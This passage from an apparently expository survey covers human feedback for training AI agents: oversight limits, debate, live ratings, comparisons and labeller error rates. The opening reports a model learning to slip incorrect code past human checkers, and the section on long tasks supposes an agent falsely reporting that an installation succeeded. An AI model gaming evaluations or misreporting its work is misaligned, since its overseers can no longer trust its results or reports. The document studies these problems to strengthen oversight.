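Tools speed up checking but can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 study of people checking the work of computer-use agents, 12 participants found errors faster with an improved display of the agent's steps. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, the most natural way to check it, but a model rewarded for passing simple tests learned to get incorrect code past their tests.

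Less is known about the effect of expertise. Wen and colleagues hired experienced people but did not compare them with more or less expert people. Practice alone can help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of unaided raters rose from 75% to 83% between the first and last rounds of fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind.

Splitting a task gives the teacher less to judge at a time. Jain and colleagues had people rate single sentences because reliable reference answers were easier to get for a sentence than for a whole response. This works for facts that stand alone, but less well for a program whose parts are each correct and fail together, or for a robot that performs every step properly in the wrong order.

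### AI help for the teacher

An AI assistant can help a person who is giving labels by looking things up, pointing out flaws or arguing a case, but the person may simply adopt the assistant's opinion. Jain and colleagues tested this on 280 sentences from Google's Gemini that their fact-checking model was unsure about. The model was right on 60% of them, and unaided raters on 69%. Raters who saw the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusions, reached 73%. They did better than unaided raters when the model was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong.

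When raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to between 84% and 86% where the model was right but fell significantly where it was wrong, so the overall gain disappeared. Once the raters had more practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than having no help.

A single adviser who argues for one side is particularly risky. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to an AI system that argued for a randomly chosen side. When the system argued against their judgment, only 49% of people who had been correct kept it, while 75% of those who had been mistaken corrected it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy went from 61% to 60%.

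In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws in it. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70% in the same study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain with 507 participants across five experimental conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and by design about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser.

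Those gains are real, but 58% is a poor score when guessing gives 50%. Participants who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the sample. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which did not improve on unaided rating. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests one reason for the mixed results. Debate has helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and has given no consistent advantage otherwise.

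AI help therefore weakens but does not refute the claim that difficulty is a fundamental limit. In all these trials the researchers already knew the right answers, so someone with enough time and information could do the tasks. The trials don't show what happens when nobody can check the answers. The best available hint comes from a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), and it is discouraging. Debate gave overseers the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

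### When one judgment covers a day's work

The 2017 contractors could watch everything they compared in a few seconds. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A teacher who spends ten minutes reviewing the result of an eight-hour task spends about 2% of the time a person would need to do it, and must review two such results to make a comparison.

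Careful judgments also take far longer. Rahman and colleagues' participants took about 11 minutes per claim, even though each claim was a single sentence. At that rate, the 700 comparisons once used to train a simulated robot would take 128 hours instead of less than an hour.

The teacher also has more to judge. Someone comparing two clips of a running robot only has to decide which looks better, but someone judging a day of programming has to find out whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the agent broke anything along the way, and whether the tests it passed cover the cases that matter. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) designed a study around this difference in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants worked with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers tracked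 whether people moved from a surface check to evaluating the task itself, and then to finding and fixing the defect. When the checks miss a defect, a teacher who relies on them will reward the defective code.

Teachers have so much to inspect that they are likely to start from the agent's own summary of its work. This breaks the assumption in Lang and colleagues' theory that the agent cannot directly write what the teacher sees. In the CUDA example, the agent could only leave out a message, but an agent that writes the summary can also falsely state that the installation succeeded. The teacher then needs evidence that the agent cannot edit, such as a log kept by the operating system, a test the agent has never seen, or a part of the work chosen at random after the agent has finished.

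## Choosing the form of feedback

Even a teacher who can see everything relevant has to express their judgment in a form the agent can learn from. In a live rating, the teacher signals good or bad while the agent acts, for example by pressing a button. In a clip rating, the teacher grades a finished clip of the agent's behavior, and in a comparison, the teacher picks the better of two clips. Teachers can also recommend actions, and some methods weight these recommendations by the teacher's estimated reliability.

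### What each form asks of the teacher

Live ratings demand the most attention from the teacher, who has to watch continuously, react quickly and keep to one standard for the whole session. A late signal rewards the wrong action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a signal arrived.

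Rating a finished clip removes the time pressure of live feedback, but the teacher needs a scale and has to remember what a 3 meant fifty clips ago. Comparing two clips needs no scale, but the teacher must watch both to give one answer, and that answer doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was or whether both were bad.

The contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per answer, a rate of 120 to 200 comparisons in ten minutes. Software that records a live rating twice a second collects 1,200 ratings in the same time. How useful those ratings are depends on what they mean, and researchers disagree about that.

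### What live praise means

The simplest approach is to use each feedback signal as the reward, but the agent may then find a way to collect praise forever. If a teacher praises a robot for approaching a door, the robot can back away and approach again. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which such loops were common.

TAMER, a method from 2009, treats the signal as the long-term value of an action. As the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues explains, it learns a function $\hat{H}$ that predicts the teacher's signal for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. If $h_i$ is the teacher's $i$-th signal, the method minimises the total squared error

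$$\sum_i \left(h_i - \hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. This assumes that an action in a given situation always deserves the same signal, regardless of how the agent currently behaves.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) without that assumption. It treats the signal as the action's advantage, meaning its improvement over the agent's current behaviour:

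$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows its current policy, and $V$ is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. A positive signal makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and giving no signal has no effect.

An experiment with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, shows the difference. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer used many rapid button presses to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot, learning with TAMER, then drove forward.

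Suppose, for example, that the rapid presses added up to a signal of 5 for staying, while driving forward had earned 3. TAMER treats the single press as a new measurement of the value of staying, equal to 1. Its prediction for staying drops, and once it falls below 3, the robot drives forward. COACH treats a signal of 1 as positive feedback, so staying becomes more likely.

The advantage also explains why a teacher's praise would fade. If staying is worth 5 and driving forward is worth 3, a robot that stays half the time averages 4, so staying has an advantage of 1. Once the robot stays 90% of the time, it averages 4.8 and the advantage falls to 0.2. When it always stays, the advantage is zero. A teacher who gradually stops praising the robot as it learns to stay is therefore giving COACH accurate feedback.

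To test whether people judge this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same safe but slow detour. The dogs' behaviour differed only in the first two rounds. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden area, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

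The same step thus earned praise or criticism depending on the dog's history, which contradicts TAMER's assumption. The results don't fit the advantage exactly either, because a dog that repeats its usual route does no better or worse than usual, so its score should have been near zero. The workers probably judged the dog partly against its past and partly against the best route.

A teacher's silence is also ambiguous. The 2021 survey describes some teachers who mostly praise, some who mostly punish and some who do little of either. It also cites an experiment in which the instructions changed what silence meant. Anyone collecting live ratings should tell teachers how the algorithm will treat silence.

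### From hand-made features to neural networks

With COACH, the TurtleBot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned three of them but not the two that combined simpler skills. The only trainer was one of the researchers, and the robot's input consisted of image features that the team had designed by hand.

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH replace those features with neural networks. Both first train a network to compress images, so that the agent doesn't have to learn to process them from the teacher's few signals. Both also store past signals and learn from them repeatedly. According to the 2021 survey, agents trained with Deep TAMER eventually played better than their trainers.

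*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested both methods in Minecraft. With Deep COACH, an agent needed 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals to learn either to walk to a gold block or to patrol the edge of a room. Deep TAMER's agent also learned to reach the gold block, but when patrolling it kept stopping, and in some runs it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The Deep COACH agent also had lapses but nearly always corrected itself. The trainers gave feedback less often as the agent improved, as expected if feedback reflects the advantage. However, the trainers were two of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

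COACH interprets feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behavior, so stored signals can become outdated. Praise given in minute two means that the action was better than what the agent was doing then, but by minute ten the same action may be worse than usual. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how often the agent chooses each action, but not for changes in the behavior the teacher was comparing it with.

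COACH has a bigger limitation. As Christiano and colleagues point out, it learns only in episodes where a person gives feedback. Longer training needs a model that can give feedback in the person's place, as the reward model does in their own method.

### GUIDE and the effect of the teacher

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) built such a model for live ratings. The teacher hovers the mouse over a scale while watching, which produces a continuous rating at every step. GUIDE goes back to treating the signal as a reward and adds it to the game's own rewards, which are much rarer. It shifts the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time. A second network learns to predict the ratings and replaces the teacher after ten minutes.

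Fifty adults without any training taught agents to play bowling and two maze games from images. In one maze game the agent had to find a treasure, and in the other it had to catch an opponent. All the methods did about equally well at bowling. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without human feedback. Averaged over all 50 teachers, it was up to 40 points higher than that of a version of Deep TAMER. The comparison with Deep TAMER favours GUIDE, because GUIDE's agents also learned from the game's rewards, while the Deep TAMER version was trained to maximise only the predicted human rating.

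The quality of live ratings depends heavily on who gives them. Before training agents, the participants took six short tests of skills such as reflexes, mentally rotating shapes and recognising a maze from a video. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The tests of rotating shapes and fitting them together were the best predictors of success. The study can't establish whether spatial skill itself helps or whether attentive people do well at both the tests and the teaching.

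### Turning live ratings into comparisons

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the ratings of these 50 people and noticed that a teacher often rated almost identical behaviour very differently at different times. They attribute this to drift, in which wandering around the maze earns praise early on and criticism later. They support this explanation with plots and example images, but did not test it by having people rate the same clip twice. If they are right, a network that predicts the raw ratings has to fit contradictory numbers.

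Pref-GUIDE converts the ratings into comparisons:

1. Take ten consecutive ratings from one teacher, which cover five seconds. Each rating belongs to a very short segment of three images and the agent's actions.
2. Pair every segment in this window with every other, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. In each pair, the segment with the higher rating wins.
3. Call the pair a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the range. On a scale from −1 to 1 the threshold is 0.1, so 0.40 and 0.46 tie but 0.40 and 0.60 do not.
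4. Move the window along and repeat, then fit a reward model to all of that teacher's pairs with the Bradley–Terry model.

The Individual version stops there. In the Voting version, all 50 reward models compare pairs of segments from one another's sessions. Their average vote becomes a new label between 0 and 1, which is near one half when the models disagree. A final reward model learns from these labels.

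The short window works because a constant standard cancels out. Suppose a rating is the quality $q$ of the behaviour minus the teacher's current standard $b$. The difference between two ratings is then

$$(q_A - b) - (q_B - b) = q_A - q_B$$

The standard may change a lot over ten minutes but probably changes very little over five seconds. The same cancellation should remove most of the effect of fading praise, since the agent hardly improves in five seconds.

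The conversion also creates many labels. If the window moves one rating at a time, ten minutes of feedback gives 1,200 ratings and more than 10,000 different pairs. The pairs contain no new human judgments, though, and one careless rating can spoil up to 18 of them.

With the 15 highest scorers as teachers, Individual beat GUIDE in all three games, and removing either the windows or the ties made Individual worse. But with all 50 teachers, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure game, which Ji and Chen blame on poor feedback from some participants. A short window helps when a teacher's standard shifts over several minutes, but not when the teacher isn't paying attention. In that case, the differences within a window are mostly noise, and Pref-GUIDE still treats any difference above the threshold as a full preference.

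Voting did best in every game, both for the top 15 and for the whole group. In the mazes it even beat a reward hand-designed by experts, which the GUIDE study had regarded as an upper bound. But voting used more than eight hours of human feedback in each maze game, while an individual reward model used ten minutes. Ji and Chen therefore also tried training one model on everybody's pairs, one of several other ways to combine feedback from different teachers. This model did better than voting at bowling but not in the mazes.

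### Scores or comparisons for finished clips

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them. They didn't measure this difference, but they did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from exact scores, using a scripted teacher that knew the true return of every clip. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

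The scripted teacher made no mistakes, so human inconsistency can't explain the result for the robots. The researchers think the cause was that the returns varied so much in size that exact numbers were hard to predict. The experiment is a good argument against training a network to reproduce precise scores, but it has little bearing on coarse grades such as "bad", "okay" and "good".

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method for learning from such grades. R4 repeatedly draws one clip from each grade and ranks the clips by predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the grades. For example, if three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Only the order of the grades matters, so nobody has to decide how far "good" is from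 "okay".

Eight people tried it on two simulated robots, the Hopper and the Reacher arm. They chose their own scales, could add a lower grade if a worse clip turned up, and could skip clips they were unsure about. The scales ranged from 4 to 12 grades, and people used them very unevenly, with some grades containing a single clip. This is risky with R4 because a clip alone in its grade is part of every draw, so if its grade is wrong, the error recurs in every draw.

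Despite these differences, 100 ratings per person were enough to train a Hopper to an average return of 1,410, while an older rating method reached 724 with the same ratings. Participants also found the work easy, rating its workload at an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three did not fill in the questionnaire.

Kharyal and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare clips, so their study can't show whether people teach better with ratings or with comparisons. In simulations with the same number of labels, R4 did as well as or better than three comparison methods, including PEBBLE. But the simulations leave out the main weakness of human raters, who can forget what a grade means. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found rating less effort than comparing, whereas Christiano and colleagues had the impression that people compare more consistently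 than they rate. Both could be right, since ratings can be easy to give but hard to give consistently.

Ratings do make better use of clips that take a long time to watch. Someone who sorts 100 clips evenly into five grades puts 4,000 pairs in order, while showing the same clips two at a time yields 50 comparisons. As with Pref-GUIDE, errors in these pairs are correlated, because one misgraded clip affects many pairs.

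### How long a clip should be

Comparing single images usually provides too little information. Christiano and colleagues, again using a scripted teacher, found that they would have needed many more comparisons to match their robot results with single frames instead of clips. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, because one answer covers more moments and doesn't show which of them decided it.

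People shown very short clips spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain clip length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length. As a compromise, the researchers looked for the shortest clips in this proportional range and settled on one to two seconds.

Kharyal and colleagues chose a similar length for the Hopper. They found 50 steps, or 0.4 seconds of simulated time, too short to judge and set the limit at 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds. They avoided much longer clips because these tend to make a reward harder to learn. Atari clips, however, were often easier to compare when they were longer and gave more context, so two seconds is not a general rule. For a new task, researchers can run a pilot that times teachers at several clip lengths to find where the proportional range begins.

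### What "equal" and "can't compare" add

An "equal" button lets teachers report a tie instead of picking at random. In the earlier example, two clips have predicted returns of 3 and 1, and the reward model gives the first a 0.88 chance of being preferred. A tie counts as 0.5, so it narrows the gap between the predicted returns with a gradient of 0.38. If the teacher has to choose and picks at random, the label widens the gap with a gradient of 0.12 half the time and narrows it with a gradient of 0.88 the other half. The average is the same 0.38, but it takes many random labels to approach it, while a single tie gives exactly that gradient.

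In Atari games with rare rewards, two clips often both scored zero, and the scripted teacher labeled them a tie. Christiano and colleagues found that such ties still provide a lot of information as long as there aren't too many. A reward model trained only on ties would learn only to rate everything equally.

Unlike "equal", "can't compare" covers clips that may differ greatly in ways the teacher can't see. If the pendulum is out of view in one clip and the teacher can only answer "equal", the label will train the reward model to predict similar returns for two clips whose true returns may be far apart. Leaving the pair out avoids that error but gives the reward model no feedback on that kind of clip.

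Neither button lets a teacher report that both clips are bad. Ratings are the better choice when that matters, for instance when the agent must reach a minimum standard before anyone uses it.

### Comparing groups of clips

The layout of the screen can also change how many labels people give and how many are wrong. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arranged all the clips in a circular chart with similar behaviour side by side. Teachers could select two groups of clips, remove any that didn't fit, and choose the better group. The software then turned each answer into as many pairs as there were clips in the larger group.

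Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught the Hopper with this display and with ordinary pairs, spending 21 minutes on each. Judged against the programmed reward, 12.8% of the labels from pairs were wrong, compared with 10.8% of those from groups. The group display also produced 86.7% more labels, and so about 1.9 times as many correct ones.

This doesn't show that people judged more accurately, because the software suggested groups that looked clearly different, which may be easier to compare. The labels are also less independent than labels from separate answers, because one mistake about two groups of eight clips can produce eight wrong labels. When the researchers used every possible pair between the groups, the agents often got stuck with poor behaviour.

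The average return was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with only ten people this difference was not statistically significant. Simulations suggest that much of the benefit comes from having more labels. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels, comparing groups picked by the software did worse than comparing pairs. Letting simulated teachers choose the groups did slightly better than comparing pairs, though not significantly.

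The participants considered the group display more efficient but harder to use. The person who trained the best agent found it more mentally demanding than pairs. The group display suits trained teachers who work with up to about 200 clips at a time, the limit the researchers recommend. For crowd workers who label for a few minutes, a display with two clips and four buttons is probably enough.

### Matching the form to the task

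| Task | Form of feedback | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can learn within minutes while someone watches | Live ratings, treated as improvement over current behaviour (COACH) | Reaction time, and what silence means |
| Training continues after the teacher has left | Live ratings, turned into comparisons within short windows (Pref-GUIDE) | Inattentive teachers; use several people if possible |
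| Good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to grade | Comparisons of short clips, with "equal" and "can't compare" | Clips too short to understand |
| Clips take long to watch, or must meet a minimum standard | Ratings with a few clearly described grades | Grades that change meaning or contain very few clips |
| Trained teachers have many similar clips to label | Comparisons of groups | Clips that don't belong in their group |

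## Measuring how often teachers err and contradict themselves

Researchers can check how reliable a teacher's labels are by asking the teacher the same question twice, asking several teachers the same question, or mixing in questions to which they already have a trusted answer. These checks detect different faults, and a teacher can pass any one of them while giving bad labels.

### What each check can show

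Asking people the same question twice shows how often they contradict themselves. In *FARPLS* (2024), a study of screens for labelling robot videos, 42 people compared clips of a robot arm picking up and placing objects. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and unknowingly labelled ten of them twice. People whose screen showed only the two videos side by side repeated their earlier answer 79% of the time. The rate was 89% for people whose screen also marked events such as collisions, charted unusual features of each clip and reminded them to take breaks. Some repeats may have come soon enough for people to remember their earlier answer, so both figures could be too high.

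The two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they felt about their labels, so self-reported confidence is a poor substitute for asking people to label the same items again.

Asking teachers the same question twice doesn't reveal mistakes they make both times. For example, the teachers who mistook a hovering robot hand for one grasping an object would probably have approved the same clip again the next day.

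Giving several teachers the same question measures disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right, or whether anyone is wrong.

Researchers can measure the error rate directly only on questions with a trusted answer, and the result always depends on the reference they use. The 60% error rate for the pen task, for example, is relative to a programmed reward. Published studies use different references, including a game's score, an expert's opinion or a model's prediction, so comparing their error rates directly is risky.

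### From agreement to error

Researchers often know how much their teachers agree but have no trusted answers. Under strong assumptions, they can still estimate the error rate. Suppose two teachers answer a question with two options, and each is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for the error rate gives

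$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2p - 1}}{2}$$

If the teachers agree on 73% of questions, $e$ is about 16%. Both are then right on 70.4% of questions and both wrong on 2.6%. The equation has a second solution, 84%, because two teachers who are wrong that often would agree at the same rate.

The same calculation works for one teacher who answers twice, if an error the first time doesn't make an error the second time more likely. The 79% and 89% in *FARPLS* would then correspond to error rates of 12% and 6%.

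Inferring teachers' error rate from how often they agree gives too low an estimate if they share mistakes. Suppose that the clips fool both teachers on 10% of questions, and that the teachers err independently on the rest. If they agree on 73% of all questions, their true error rate is about 27%, rather than the 16% inferred by assuming that all their errors are independent.

The simple formula can underestimate the error rate even when teachers aren't fooled by the same trick. If 40% of pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and each teacher independently errs on 34% of the others, they again agree 73% of the time. Their overall error rate, however, is about 21%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this kind of pattern, so this will often happen.

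The rate at which two teachers disagree sets a lower limit on their average error rate. When they give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 27% of such questions, their average error rate is at least 13.5%.

High agreement can mislead when the labellers are language models. *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, compared human and model judgments on 300 pairs of responses. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and models more than 90%. The formula would put the models' error rate at about 5% or less. But models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, and their agreement can't rule that out.

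### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so 73% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two people, measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person kept the same mix of answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When both options are equally common, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Fleiss' kappa applies to larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers.

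When answers are evenly split between two options, kappa equals $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is each teacher's error rate, if errors are independent. A kappa of 0.46 implies the same 16% error rate, so correcting for chance agreement adds no information about accuracy. Like raw agreement, kappa does not detect mistakes that teachers share.

Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly all answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when an assistant should use a person's remembered preferences, two people checked 200 controlled pairs. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. On another question, covering 400 situations, one person rejected three cases and the other rejected six different ones. Their agreement was 97.75% and their kappa was −0.01.

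Neither number is strong evidence of whether these people could recognise a bad item, since they saw hardly any they considered bad. In comparisons, randomly choosing which clip goes on the left keeps the two answers about equally common, but for approve-or-reject questions the researcher has to include enough failures.

### Error rates for agent behaviour

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated a crowd of teachers in *Crowd-PrefRL*. To make the errors realistic, they gave most teachers error rates between 15% and 40%, citing an earlier study that found human error rates of 12% to 37%.

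That range comes from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 playthroughs by agents of varying skill, which gives 66 pairs per game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched two recordings side by side and chose the better performance or "not sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and kept the most common one, dropping pairs where the top answers tied or "not sure" won. They measured accuracy against the game's own score.

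| Game | Pairs kept, out of 66 | Majority labels that contradicted the score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 59 | 11.9% |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 15.3% |
| Seaquest | 56 | 19.6% |
| Pong | 54 | 20.4% |
| Hero | 58 | 22.4% |
| Qbert | 58 | 24.1% |
| Beam Rider | 54 | 37.0% |
| Enduro | 58 | 41.4% |

The 12–37% error range comes from the accuracies of 63% to 88% in the paper's main text, but the appendix also lists Enduro. There are too few Enduro pairs to distinguish the workers' result statistically from random guessing.

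These are also error rates for a vote among six people, excluding the pairs they found hardest to settle, though Chhan and colleagues used them as rates for individual teachers. If workers erred independently and nobody chose "not sure", individual error rates of about 33% and 45% would produce error rates of 12% and 37% for the majority vote.

The number of dropped pairs suggests that the errors weren't independent. If they had been, three-to-three ties alone should have removed about 14 pairs in Breakout and 20 in Beam Rider at those individual rates, but the researchers dropped only 7 and 12. The labelers probably made many of the same mistakes, so individual rates may have been closer to the majority's, though we can't tell how much closer from the published totals. Brown and colleagues expected these labels to be worse than those of people who know the task, partly because some online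 workers click at random.

### Agreement between people who label text

Language-model developers collect far more human comparisons than robotics researchers do, and agreement varies widely with the material. *TaP* compares its agreement rate of almost 80% with rates of 60–75% in earlier work.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each labelled by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of comparisons. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

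The paper treats 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agree, as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on these labels can predict them. That limit is too low if the disagreement comes from independent errors. Each expert would then be wrong about 17% of the time, so a model that always gave the right answer would match a single expert about 83% of the time. Two experts match less often because both make mistakes.

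People barely agree on some judgments. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three people chose between responses in emotional conversations. Pairs of them agreed on 57.6% of choices on average, and one pair agreed on just 49.1%. The paper attributes this to real differences in preference, so converting the figure into an error rate would make little sense.

Allowing ties can account for much of the disagreement between judges. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people each judged 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the others, which raises measured agreement whether or not that person was wrong. The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the cases where two people differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well,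 with an average kappa of 0.68.

### Estimated noise in public datasets

Most public datasets have neither repeats nor trusted answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated their noise with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. The estimate is the share of samples that Cleanlab flagged:

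| Dataset | Who labelled it | Flagged samples |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

These rates measure how often labels disagree with a classifier, so they are not measured human error rates. A label may look wrong because the person made a mistake or because the classifier can't predict what people prefer. The classifier may also miss mistakes that labellers make consistently, because those are easy to predict. If nearly 48% of the labels in SHP really were random errors, the dataset's labels would contain almost no information.

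Pan and colleagues also base their method on scores for individual responses, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. A good response that lost to a better one can look mislabelled when a classifier evaluates it alone. The table is useful for deciding which data to inspect first, but we can't conclude from it that the people who provided SHP's feedback were 30 times as careless as those who provided PKU-SafeRLHF's.

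### When one person gives conflicting scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should ask whether an answer expresses a preference at all before correcting it or combining it with others. They examined two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated a chatbot's responses in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was.

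The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as a conflict when its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 conflicts in 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 in 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%).

The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% conflict. Many of these may not be contradictions, because similar prompts can receive different responses. Of 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts in the smaller pool, only 65 also had the same response. The other 70 could each be a good answer and a worse one.

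The PluriHarms pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of these to be the same request in different words, and people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs but 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

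The reactor requests also differed by 15 points on average across all raters. The wording may have swayed the raters, or many of them may have seen a real difference that the researcher did not.

In the other four pairs, the researcher expected one prompt to be more harmful, but people scored it at least 15 points lower than the milder one in 8% of cases. Across all seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues classify 11.6% of cases as strongly inconsistent, about a third of the 36% from the simpler count.

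### Four types of response

To see what might cause conflicts, the researchers looked at 44 PRISM cases in which one person had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted the cases into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example: one person's scores for one response | Cases | Suggested remedy |
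|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | Ask the question more carefully |
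| Measurement artifact | A failure of the procedure, such as not reading or misunderstanding the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may not be fully settled | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | Use it for training |

These percentages don't show how common each type is among labels in general. The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores conflicted. This excludes people who gave the same score twice, so a stable preference would rarely appear in the sample.

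The classification also depends on the researchers' interpretation. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a stable preference about such content. The strong link they report between content and type therefore partly results from their method.

The distinction still matters for training an agent. Someone comparing two equally clumsy failed backflips may have no preference, while someone comparing a high flip with a neat one may choose based on whichever quality they happen to notice. Collecting more votes on the first pair adds nothing, but written instructions about height and neatness could make answers to the second more stable. Repeating questions can't reveal every problem, however. A teacher who always reads "better" as "faster" will look perfectly consistent even if the researcher meant "smoother".

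### Do inconsistent people judge harm more leniently?

Random errors should make ratings less precise without moving their average much. But in PluriHarms, people whose inconsistency was below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, where they repeatedly draw groups of five raters, they report a count of 17 prompts.

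But this analysis does not use repeat questions. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's scores}}$$

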